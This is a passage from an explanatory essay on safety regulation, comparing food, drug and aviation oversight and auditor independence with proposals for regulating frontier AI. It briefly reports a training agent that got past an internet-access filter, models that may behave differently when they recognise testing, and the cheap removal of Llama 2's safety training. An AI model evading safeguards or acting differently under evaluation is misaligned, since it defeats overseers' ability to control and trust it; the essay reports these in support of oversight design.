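3. It sets a limit for each point. The centre of the chicken might have to reach 165°F (74°C).
4. A worker measures the temperature of every batch.
5. If a batch reaches only 158°F, the worker holds it back. The company cooks it again or throws it away, then finds out what went wrong with the oven.
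6. Someone else checks that the system works, for instance by testing the thermometer in iced water.
7. The company records all of this, and inspectors can read the records.

The limit comes from experiments. At a constant temperature, heat kills the same fraction of the surviving bacteria in each minute. If D is the time it takes to kill 90% of them, and N₀ is the number at the start, the number left after a time t is

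N = N₀ × 10^(−t/D)

US rules for cooked poultry allow no more than one Salmonella bacterium in ten million to survive. Reaching that level takes seven periods of length D, the time needed to kill 90% of the bacteria at a given temperature. If D were 30 seconds, the chicken would need three and a half minutes. D shrinks rapidly as the temperature rises, and at 165°F all seven periods take a few seconds in total. A worker can therefore learn more about the batch by measuring its temperature than a laboratory can by testing 60 packs.

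The FDA made HACCP compulsory for seafood in 1997. The Department of Agriculture, which oversees meat and poultry, phased it in from 1998.

### Inspection and recall

In 2008 and 2009, peanut products from a single company gave more than 700 people Salmonella, and nine of them died. A private auditor had given one of its factories a top rating. Congress responded with the Food Safety Modernization Act, which became law in January 2011 and moved the FDA's work from reacting to outbreaks towards preventing them. Under the act:

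- most food factories that had no HACCP rules must write a similar plan;
- the FDA must inspect high-risk factories in the United States at least every three years and others every five;
- it can order a recall of almost any food it oversees, whereas before it could do so only for infant formula;
- it can suspend a factory's registration, without which the factory may not sell food.

The FDA must first give a company the chance to recall the food voluntarily, and companies nearly always take it. The agency did not issue its first compulsory order under the act until 2018, for supplements containing kratom, a plant-based drug. The power is still useful because a company is more likely to agree to a request that the agency could turn into an order.

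The FDA has been weaker on inspection. Congress's auditors reported in January 2025 that it had missed its inspection targets every year since 2018. The Department of Agriculture inspects much more closely. Its inspectors examine every carcass in a slaughterhouse and visit meat-processing plants at least once per shift. The department can't order a recall, but it can force a plant to stop by withdrawing its inspectors.

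### Whether the rules have reduced illness

Milk is the best evidence that process control works. In 1938 it caused about a quarter of recorded American disease outbreaks from food and water, and now it causes less than 1%. Pasteurisation, which typically heats milk to 161°F for 15 seconds, accounts for much of the decline, though refrigerators and healthier cows also helped.

The record for chicken is less encouraging. About 20% of chicken carcasses tested positive for Salmonella before HACCP, and around 11% did in the first years afterwards. The rate gradually rose to 16% by 2005, then fell to about 7% by 2008 after the Department of Agriculture put pressure on the worst plants. But Americans were about as likely to have a confirmed Salmonella infection in 2010 as in the late 1990s, though infections with the most notorious strain of E. coli fell by 44% over the same period.

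Part of the reason may be that the department banned that strain from minced beef outright in 1994, while companies may still sell raw chicken with Salmonella on it. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the department could not close a plant just for failing its Salmonella tests. In 2024 the department proposed banning the most contaminated raw chicken, but it withdrew the proposal in April 2025. Other possible explanations are that people also catch Salmonella from eggs, vegetables and pet reptiles, and that a test that only detects whether the bacteria are present doesn't measure how many there are or how dangerous they are.

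The effect of inspections is even harder to measure. Los Angeles County began making restaurants display their hygiene grades in 1998, and the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hospital admissions for food poisoning had fallen by 20%. In 2019, Daniel Ho and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that a Salmonella outbreak in southern California had inflated the earlier numbers, and that there was no good evidence that the grades had any effect.

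Nobody has a convincing estimate of the 2011 act's effect either. Official statisticians estimate that laboratories confirm only about one in 29 Salmonella infections, and changes in laboratory methods during the 2010s raised the count. So premise 4 is well supported for particular controls, such as heating milk, but much less certain for food regulation as a whole.

### Ingredients that companies judge for themselves

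Food generally needs no approval, but since 1958 a company has needed the FDA's permission before it uses a new additive. Substances that are "generally recognized as safe", or GRAS, are exempt. Congress had familiar ingredients such as salt and vinegar in mind. Experts must generally agree that the substance is safe, either because of published science or because people were already eating it before 1958. The company can decide for itself whether its ingredient qualifies, and it doesn't have to tell the FDA.

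In 2022 the meal company Daily Harvest put tara flour, made from the seeds of a South American tree, into a lentil dish. The FDA received about 400 reports of illness but never established that the flour caused them. In 2024, two years after people ate the dish, it concluded that tara flour was not generally recognised as safe and needed approval.

On 10 August 2026 the FDA proposed making companies notify it of food ingredients they consider "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS). Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026) traces the proposal to a March 2025 instruction from the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and counts seven exceptions. According to Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026), a company could sell the ingredient without waiting for the FDA to review its notice. Failing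 to notify would not in itself make the food illegal, but the FDA would consider it when choosing which ingredients to examine.

The FDA may lack the legal power to require even this. AGG's *Self-GRAS No More?* (2026) predicts a court challenge, because the agency wrote in 2016 that it lacked "express statutory authority" to require notices. Keller and Heckman's *FDA Announces Proposed Mandatory GRAS Notification Rule* (2026) reports that Kennedy has said Congress may need to give the agency more power. The public can comment on the proposed rule until 9 December 2026. If it becomes final, it would take effect after 60 days, and companies would have another 18 months to comply. For now, companies can still judge the safety of their own ingredients in private.

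AI developers judge the safety of their own models in much the same way. OpenAI's advisory group, for example, decided that o3 fell below the company's own danger threshold. A food company is at least supposed to show that experts would generally agree with its judgment. Requiring AI developers to notify a regulator of their models and give reasons for their safety judgments would be a modest first step. The regulator would learn which models exist and could decide which to examine first, though the requirement would not stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model.

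### How a drug gets approved

American drug regulation also began without approval before sale, and a 1906 law let the government act against bad medicines only once they were on the market. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company started selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for throat infections. The company had checked its flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for an AI regulator, recounts that the liquid contained diethylene glycol, a chemical used in antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the medicine. It could seize the bottles only because Massengill had called the product an "elixir", which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol.

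Congress has required evidence that a drug is safe before it is sold since 1938, and evidence that it works since 1962. A company now tests a new drug on animals first, and needs the FDA's agreement before testing it on people. Human trials usually start with a few dozen healthy volunteers, then move to hundreds of patients, and finally to thousands. FDA experts then review the evidence for six to ten months before deciding whether the company may sell the drug. Delay can also cause harm, because patients can die while they wait.

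The veto also gives companies a reason to behave well. Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even a rich company will soon need the FDA's approval again and wants to stay on good terms with it. This pressure drops after a drug is approved. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, but had completed only 26 of them five years later.

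### Drug-style approval for AI

Carpenter and Ezell see two main obstacles to drug-style approval for AI. A regulator would struggle to enforce rules on testing, development and release, and, perhaps more important, AI lacks the well-defined, measurable dangers that drug approval relies on. They add that evidence about AI is harder to pool. Doctors can combine the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule, but if a thousand companies have each modified an AI model in their own way, regulators may learn little about the other versions from an accident with one. Someone could also steal an AI model that never went on sale, whereas an abandoned drug is usually harmless.

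Testers also tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. American regulators ran stress tests on financial institutions before 2008, but they modeled too small a fall in house prices. Even good tests need people to enforce them. US agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and nothing comparable exists for AI.

Approval is still possible for AI, and Carpenter and Ezell do not claim otherwise. Drug approval took most of a century to develop, alongside statistics and pharmacology, so AI regulators might start with reporting duties and learn from the reports. Carpenter and Ezell recognize that waiting is a problem because the first catastrophe could be too large to learn from.

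*Certified Safe* is more optimistic. It adapts the FAA's method to a hypothetical Federal AI Administration, with approval at several stages:

1. While planning a model, the developer reports how much computing power it will use. Only models above 10^26 operations go further.
2. Before training, the developer describes the model and its security, and predicts how capable the model will be at several points during training. It may not start without permission.
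3. During training, it tests saved versions of the model against those predictions. Meanwhile it agrees with the regulator on the requirements for release and on the experiments that will test them.
4. After training, the developer runs the experiments. The regulator has full access to the model and repeats some of them, ideally without saying in advance which. It then permits or refuses release.
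5. After release, the model faces further tests and inspections, and the regulator can suspend or revoke its certificate.

The predictions are well designed because developers have a reason to make them accurate. If a model already matched the best in the world a third of the way through training, the regulator could pause the run. A developer that guesses too low risks such a pause, and one that guesses too high has to pay for security it does not need.

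Proving safety would still be difficult under this plan. *Certified Safe* rates five obstacles as serious, including writing a complete list of requirements, showing that a model meets them, and secret use inside the company. Computing power is also an unstable threshold, because developers learn to build more capable models with less of it. A 2021 model with 280 billion adjustable parameters did worse on a standard test than a late-2023 model with 7 billion.

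Two of the paper's assumptions are now outdated. The first was that secret training would be easy to detect, partly because a presidential order required the owners of large data centres to report them, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The second was that a developer releases a new generation of models every one to two years, but Anthropic released both Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 within a few months of each other in 2026.

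Other writers disagree about what a regulator should approve. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), based partly on interviews with 20 experts, compares general-purpose models with the FDA's riskiest class of medical devices, which includes pacemakers. It recommends approval of the model itself before sale and a second approval for high-risk uses. The institute admits that the cost could favour large companies, and that the FDA mostly judges a device for a narrow purpose.

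*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the New York research group AI Now Institute, argues that the FDA's methods best suit finished applications. A regulator can measure how often a program that reads X-rays misses a tumour, but it cannot list everything that might go wrong with the general-purpose model it is built on. The group also wants developers to prove that their products work, because otherwise nobody can weigh the benefits against the harms.

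AI Now is probably right about hospitals and banks, where regulators already have much of the expertise. But someone who asks a general-purpose model for help with a pathogen isn't using a medical or financial application that a specialist regulator would have approved, so only checks on the model or its developer could address that risk.

### Process control for an AI developer

A developer could apply the seven steps from the chicken factory to training and running a model. The limits in this table are invented. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

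| Hazard | Control point | Limit | Log | If the limit is broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent in training reaches the internet | The link between the training computers and the outside | No connection to an unapproved address | Every attempted connection | The developer stops the run and closes the gap |
| A thief copies the weights | The computers that store them | No more than 1% of the file leaves in a day | All outgoing data | The system cuts the connection |
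| The model outgrows its security | Saved versions during training | Under 20% on a set of hacking tasks | Every score and test method | Training pauses until security improves |
| The model helps someone make a pathogen | The filter on its answers | The filter misses at most 1 in 10,000 planted requests | Every planted request and result | The developer blocks answers on biology |

The first two limits can be checked much like an oven temperature. Engineers can see whether each connection went to an approved address and measure how much data left a building. OpenAI followed something close to this procedure in September 2026, when it stopped a training run after an agent got past a filter on its internet access. Under process control, the company would also have to keep the log, explain the failure and show an inspector the repair.

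The last two limits are weaker. Experiments show that cooking chicken to 165°F kills bacteria, but no one has established that a model that scores 20% on hacking tasks is safe. For the pathogen limit, the nearest equivalent to those experiments would be a human uplift trial, which no company in the Future of Life Institute's index had run on its flagship model. Some AI models can also recognise when they are being tested, and may behave differently as a result.

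HACCP also does nothing about a hazard that the company leaves off its list. This is a bigger problem in AI, where a new model may do things no earlier one could, than in food, where new kinds of danger are fairly rare.

Inspectors would have to arrive unannounced, because a developer with a week's notice could tidy its records. They could pick a training run at random and compare its log with the data centre's own records. They could also test the filter by sending a forbidden request through it, as food factories test their metal detectors by sending a piece of metal down the line. Logs of pre-release tests would show whether testing gets shorter when a rival launches a model. A visit every three years would be far too rare, since a developer might replace all its models in between. But there are few frontier developers, so a regulator could keep inspectors on site, as the Department of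 Agriculture does in slaughterhouses.

The main weakness of process control is that a developer can keep perfect records and still release a dangerous model. The regulator then has to withdraw it. *Certified Safe* argues that the power to force a recall amounts to control over release, because no company would launch a product it expected to have to recall immediately. AI Now is less confident, and finds that the FDA's ability to act drops sharply once a product is on sale. Withdrawal is technically easy when a model runs only on computers its developer controls, because the developer can switch it off for everyone in minutes. A food company can't recall its products that quickly. Withdrawing a model becomes harder politically once hospitals and businesses depend on it.

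### Models that nobody can recall

Some developers, including Meta and Mistral, have published the weights of their models so that anyone can download them. After that, switching off the developer's own copy does not affect the copies other people have downloaded.

In 1937 the FDA recovered 234 of the 240 gallons of Massengill's medicine, because it was a liquid in bottles and the company had shipped it to known addresses. An AI model is harder to recall once people have downloaded it, because they may be anonymous and can copy it as often as they like. Model files also last indefinitely, unlike food, which gets eaten or spoils. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants websites that host models to remove harmful ones, which would slow their spread but would not remove copies from people's own computers.

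Safeguards can also be removed once a model's weights are published. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues removed most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2, a model with published weights, using less than $200 of computing. A person running the model at home can also leave out the filter in the table's last row. A developer that plans to publish weights therefore has to test the model with the changes an attacker could make, as *Certified Safe* recommends.

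Canned food poses a similar problem. If a factory heats a can too little, the bacteria that cause botulism can grow inside, and nobody can fix this once the can is in someone's kitchen. Since the 1970s the FDA has required canners of low-acid foods, such as soup and beans, to file the heating time and temperature for each product before selling it, though the agency doesn't formally approve these figures.

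Filing would suit model weights that could do only fairly mild harm if misused. It would be too weak for the most capable models, because a regulator that found a mistake a month after release couldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded. The case for drug-style approval is strongest for these models, even under a system that otherwise relies on inspection. But approval would delay some useful releases, and outside researchers learn a lot from models whose weights they can examine. Approval would also do little good if an equally capable model were already free to download, perhaps from a developer in a country that didn't require it.

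## What makes a regulator or auditor independent

A regulator that approves AI models or inspects the companies that build them must be willing to tell a powerful company that it has failed. Such a regulator is usually compared to a neutral referee. Football clubs pay for referees through the league, but most matches are still reasonably fair because the home club does not pick the referee, cannot sack him for giving the visitors a penalty, and does not decide which replays he may watch.

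Demis Hassabis and the sponsors of several US bills all want outsiders to check AI developers, but an outsider can be independent in some ways and not in others. Five questions help to tell them apart:

- Who pays the examiner?
- Who appoints the people in charge, and who can dismiss them?
- Who chooses the examiner for a particular job?
- Who controls the information that the examiner sees and publishes?
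- Where did the examiner's staff work before, and where do they hope to work next?

A restaurant critic who pays for her own dinner does well on the first three questions, but she has no right to enter the kitchen. A tax inspector can demand a company's records but may be hoping for a better-paid job with that company.

A referee also enforces rules that someone else wrote. In American aviation, the FAA both writes and applies the rules, but the NTSB investigates accidents. That separation matters when an accident is partly the regulator's fault. For example, the NTSB could blame the FAA over the 787's battery because the NTSB had not approved the battery.

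### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling airliner with engines that burn less fuel. The following summer American Airlines, one of Boeing's most loyal customers, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing responded by putting larger engines on the 737, which dated from the 1960s, instead of designing a new aircraft.

The size and position of the new engines made the aircraft unstable in some conditions, and its nose tended to rise. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. The aircraft had two sensors that measured its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could repeatedly push a level aircraft towards the ground.

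After an 18-month investigation, the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The report describes "tremendous financial pressure" on Boeing to compete with Airbus's A320neo. Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the testing of the aircraft's electronics to save money. It had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots who already flew the 737 needed simulator training for the new version.

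Boeing therefore had good reason to make MCAS look unimportant. In June 2013 its employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact".

The people who should have objected worked for Boeing, because the FAA lets manufacturers' employees carry out some of its checks, a practice called delegation. Delegation saves the government from hiring thousands of engineers, and the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best. Until 2005, the FAA generally appointed these employees one by one, and they reported to the FAA. A new system that began that year let companies choose them, and they reported to company managers. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45.

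The committee's staff found several important facts that Boeing's representatives knew and, as far as the records show, did not pass on to the FAA:

- One representative had agreed to the 2013 plan for describing MCAS.
- Four knew about a simulator test in 2012 in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly. The pilot had judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds.
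- In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor readings and about MCAS activating repeatedly, which is what later happened in both crashes.

Not all of this silence broke a rule, because the representatives often had no duty to report what they knew.

In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speeds. Hours later, it asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The FAA certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017.

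On 29 October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave false readings after take-off from Jakarta. The flight-control software, MCAS, pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off for much the same reason, killing 157. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash. China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

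In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The committee's staff also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing over a rudder cable on the 737 MAX and lightning protection on the 787. The staff called this regulatory capture. Earlier penalties were also unlikely to worry Boeing much. In 2015 it paid $12 million to settle a series of safety cases with the FAA, and its gross profit in 2018 was nearly $20 billion.

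Other investigators disagreed with parts of this account. Indonesia's accident investigators blamed maintenance mistakes and the crew's actions as well as Boeing's design. In January 2020 a committee of experts appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded that the FAA's certification system was sound and that delegation should continue. But an international panel of aviation regulators had already found too few staff in the FAA office overseeing Boeing and signs of undue pressure on Boeing's representatives. The main findings about delegation therefore don't depend on the Democratic staff alone.

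Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Under the act:

- the FAA must approve each new representative a manufacturer chooses;
- manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command;
- a manufacturer that interferes with a representative's work faces fines;
- employees of manufacturers who report safety problems have legal protection from retaliation.

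The act gave the FAA more information and more say over who does the checking, but Boeing still pays the checkers. An expert panel set up under the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had made interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate against the unit's staff.

### Two top ratings before two outbreaks

Food companies often have to show their customers a certificate from a private auditor, whom they usually hire and pay themselves. Peanut Corporation of America, whose products caused the Salmonella outbreak of 2008 and 2009, hired and paid its own auditor, as did the melon grower Jensen Farms.

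| | Peanut Corporation of America | Jensen Farms |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Peanut butter and peanut paste | Cantaloupe melons |
| Rating | "Superior", March 2008 | "Superior", 96 out of 100, July 2011 |
| Who paid for the audit | The company | The farm |
| Confirmed illnesses | 714 | 147 |
| Deaths | 9 | 33 |

The peanut company knew in advance when the auditor would visit its factory in Georgia. He was an expert on fresh produce and did not know that peanuts readily carry Salmonella. He also did not see the results of the company's own tests, which had found Salmonella about a dozen times in 2007 and 2008. The company had shipped products anyway. Nestlé, a potential customer, had sent its own auditors to two of the company's factories in 2002 and 2006. Both factories failed, and Nestlé did not buy from them. Nestlé's auditors had no reason to please the peanut company, and any problem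 they missed would have hurt Nestlé's brands.

Independence does not help much if the auditor applies a bad standard. At Jensen Farms in Colorado, the auditor spent about four hours on site, six days before the first person fell ill. He recorded that the farm washed its melons without disinfectant in the water. But under his checklist this was not a reason to fail the farm, so an auditor with no financial tie to the farm might also have passed it.

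These cases became famous because people died, and thousands of other audits may have been honest. A fair test would compare auditors who depend on the company they audit with similar auditors who don't. A team of economists ran such a test in India.

### Changing who pays the auditor

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires its dirtier factories to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year. Auditors could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the state could revoke the licence of any who cheated. But plants could buy a report for less than the measurements cost to take, so some auditors were evidently inventing the numbers.

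Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group continued to choose and pay its own auditors. For the other group, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees (about $900), high enough to cover the cost of an honest audit. Plants in the first group paid about 24,000 rupees on average.
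3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned more.

The researchers also arranged repeat measurements at some of the plants under the old system. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for soot and dust from their boilers, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. A suspiciously high 73% of the auditors' figures fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements.

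Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits. The changes reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time and were more truthful about the plants in the reformed group, which is good evidence that the old system's arrangements made auditors dishonest.

The plants with more honest auditors also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as 28%. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the state punished them most severely. It had cut off the water or electricity of about one in ten plants in the year before the experiment.

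The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced the first three together and added the fourth to all of the reformed plants. But a simple formula shows why they needed one another. An auditor profits from a false report if

g > q × L

where g is what the auditor gains by pleasing the plant, q is the chance of getting caught, and L is the loss if that happens. Suppose, with invented figures, that an auditor makes $1,000 a year from each of 15 plants and would lose all of them if the state took away its licence. If the chance of getting caught is 1%, the expected loss is $150, and it pays to lie to keep one client. If it is 20%, the expected loss is $3,000, and lying no longer pays. Random assignment lowers g, because a plant can no longer reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again, but the plant could still offer a bribe. Repeat measurements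 make the necessary bribe larger.

Increasing inspections alone had less effect. The companion report *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a separate part of the experiment that raised government inspections from about two a year to four. Inspectors found more violations, but the preliminary results showed no statistically significant fall in pollution. The researchers attributed this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a penalty.

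Gujarat extended its new audit system to the whole state in 2015. Plants pay a fixed fee, and software assigns auditors at random, so neither the plant nor an official can choose the auditor.

### Capture, and how far it goes

Public regulators can also end up serving the companies they oversee. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in 1971 that this is normal. Suppose a rule that keeps out new competitors costs each of ten million customers $5 a year and earns five companies $10 million each. No customer will spend an afternoon fighting the rule to save $5, but each company will pay for lobbyists. Politicians and officials therefore hear mostly from the companies, which can also offer them campaign donations and jobs. Stigler predicted that industries would use regulation to fix prices and shut out competitors.

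The board that controlled American air fares fits his theory well. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications to start new airlines on the main routes and approved none. Yann LeCun similarly suspects that AI companies want safety rules that freely downloadable models could not meet.

But most of the large airlines opposed deregulation, and Congress abolished the board anyway. If industries always got the regulation they wanted, the board would still exist. Stigler's theory also works less well for the FAA's safety rules, which applied to the same airlines while deaths fell over a long period. Daniel Carpenter, who co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, and the historian David Moss argued along these lines in a 2014 book, *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They said people often call a regulator captured just because they dislike its decisions. To prove capture, a critic has to show what the public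 interest required, that the regulator moved away from the public interest towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry caused this shift.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguished strong capture, in which the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, in which the regulation still does more good than harm. The evidence about the 737 MAX suggests that the FAA had a serious case of weak capture, since few passengers would think they would be safer without the agency.

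The distinction matters because weak capture calls for repairs, such as letting outside groups see the evidence and challenge decisions in court. Lawyers and economists have also described a subtler form, in which officials come to think like the people they regulate because they went to the same universities and attend the same conferences. Fines and disclosure rules do little to prevent this. Hiring some people from outside the field might help, though they would need time to learn it.

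### Referees that an industry pays for

In some industries, a self-regulatory organization makes and enforces rules for its members, who pay for it. The government usually supervises the organization. Two American examples have long track records.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees more than 3,000 firms that buy and sell investments for customers. Most of its income comes from fees those firms pay, but no firm can sell investments to the public without belonging to FINRA or a similar body. FINRA's board has more public members than industry members, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and hears appeals. FINRA bars well over a hundred people from the industry in a typical year.

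FINRA also missed one of the largest frauds in American history. Allen Stanford, a Texan financier, sold about $7 billion of worthless certificates of deposit. A review that FINRA commissioned in 2009 found that at least five sources had given it credible warnings between 2003 and 2005. Staff had hesitated partly because they doubted that FINRA had authority over such investments. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, which is publicly funded, did no better. Its own examiners had suspected Stanford since 1997, and it took him to court only in 2009.

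FINRA has had mixed results with ordinary misconduct. It publishes the disciplinary records of financial advisers, and three economists, Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, used these records to study the whole industry. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of these found another job in the industry within a year, even though their records were public.

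The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) probably has the better safety record. American electricity companies founded it in 1979, nine months after the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania. Roughly every two years, a team of about 20 people, including staff from other companies' plants, spends two weeks at each plant and grades it from 1 to 5. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but it reveals them to the heads of all the companies at a private meeting. The industry's insurer also charges higher premiums to plants with poor grades.

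American reactors have become much more reliable since then. Unplanned emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one a year by 2000. INPO deserves only part of the credit, because the public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, tightened its rules in the same period and the companies gained experience. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote the main study of INPO, thought INPO depended on the commission. His best example is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission shut the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then pressed the company's board, and the company's top executives left.

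Neither overseer caught the corrosion at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio in time. In 2002, workers found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back water at high pressure.

INPO's members had unusually good reasons to cooperate. Each knew that another serious accident anywhere could close every plant in the country. Most also had a regional monopoly when INPO began, so they lost nothing by teaching one another how to run a reactor. AI developers might also fear that one disaster could bring down their whole industry, but they compete for the same customers. An engineer who spent two weeks inside a competitor would learn things worth a great deal of money. FINRA is the more realistic model for AI because its members also compete and its own staff examine them.

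### Who can dismiss the regulator

A regulator also needs some protection from politicians, who may want to help a friendly company or punish an unfriendly one. American law used to protect the heads of many agencies from dismissal. A 1914 law, for example, let a president remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed one of its members, Rebecca Slaughter. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), the only reason she received was that her continued service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities.

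The Supreme Court upheld Rebecca Slaughter's dismissal from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on 29 June 2026, by six votes to three. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the majority's view that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who uses that power must answer to the president, who must be able to dismiss them. Executive power includes making binding rules for private companies, judging cases against them and suing them for the government. The Court overruled a 1935 decision that had protected FTC members from dismissal. The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it allowed such protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of the bank's distinct history. The dissenting judges asked why only an agency that deals with monetary policy should get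 an exception.

A commission that licensed AI models would make and enforce binding rules, so Congress probably could not protect the commissioners from dismissal. A body that only tested models and published the results could not stop a dangerous release, but its members might be easier to protect, because the Court based its decision on executive power and did not define the limits of that power.

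According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress could still require a minimum number of members to be present before an agency acts, or require more than a simple majority, so that the president's party would need a vote from the other side. The Senate can also refuse to confirm the president's nominees. The drawback is that the agency may act slowly or not at all. A deadlocked AI commission would block every release if developers needed its permission to release a model, but it could not stop any release if developers were free to go ahead unless it objected.

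The ruling does little to weaken the comparison with aircraft and medicines. No law limits a president's reasons for dismissing the heads of the FAA or the FDA, so their independence has always been mainly from industry. There is also a democratic argument for allowing dismissal, since voters who elect a president to make AI rules stricter would not want officials from the previous administration to block the change.

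### Who could referee AI

Outside evaluators of frontier models currently depend heavily on the developers. Brundage and colleagues note that most developers who share confidential information with evaluators do so under individual contracts that the public rarely sees. They also note that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The answers to the five questions for these evaluators follow, with some possible remedies.

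| Question | Outside evaluators today | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Developers, donors or governments | A compulsory fee from all developers, paid into a common fund |
| Who can end the work? | The developer, by refusing access to its next model | A legal right of access |
| Who chooses the evaluator? | Usually the developer | A public body, or a random draw |
| Who controls the information? | Mostly the developer | Power to demand records and publish findings |
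| Where do staff come from and go next? | Often other AI organisations, including developers | Waiting periods, and pay that can compete |

An evaluator can depend on a developer for access to models as well as for money. METR has said that it does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has used free access to models and computing credits. A developer that disliked METR's conclusions could give it less time with the next model, or none. Losing that time would hurt an evaluator that publishes research on new models almost as much as losing a fee.

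When AI developers pay their auditors, the conflict of interest is worse than in food auditing because there are so few clients. A food auditor with a thousand farms as clients can afford to lose one, but an AI auditor with four equally large clients would lose a quarter of its income if one left. Its managers might be tempted to soften a report even if the developer never asked them to.

Random assignment would also be less effective with so few firms. If only three auditors had the skills to examine a frontier developer, each would expect to meet the same developer again soon and would have a reason to stay on good terms. Repeat checks would therefore matter more. Some tests would be easy to repeat, since a second team with the same access could rerun a set of hacking tasks overnight. But an auditor also has to judge questions that no measurement can settle, such as whether a developer's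 managers would stop a dangerous training run.

Brundage and colleagues recommend several safeguards of this kind. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties to developers, and standard contracts would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. People who moved between a developer and an auditor would have to wait before working on certain audits. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, so they have an interest in the market they propose, though these rules would restrict them too.

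The paper's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) mostly concern the fourth question, about information. They describe how much an auditor has to take the developer's word for:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the developer provides and can mainly describe a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more confidential information and less need to trust the developer's statements. The auditor also looks at risks across the whole company. This is the paper's near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
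- **AAL-3 and AAL-4**, the two levels that are not yet feasible, leave progressively less to trust.

An audit could score well on this scale and still have a conflict of interest if the developer opened all its records to an auditor that it chose and paid. An auditor with public funding and no ties to the industry could still miss a hidden test result at AAL-1, just as the peanut company's auditor missed one. A regulator would need to set requirements for both access and independence.

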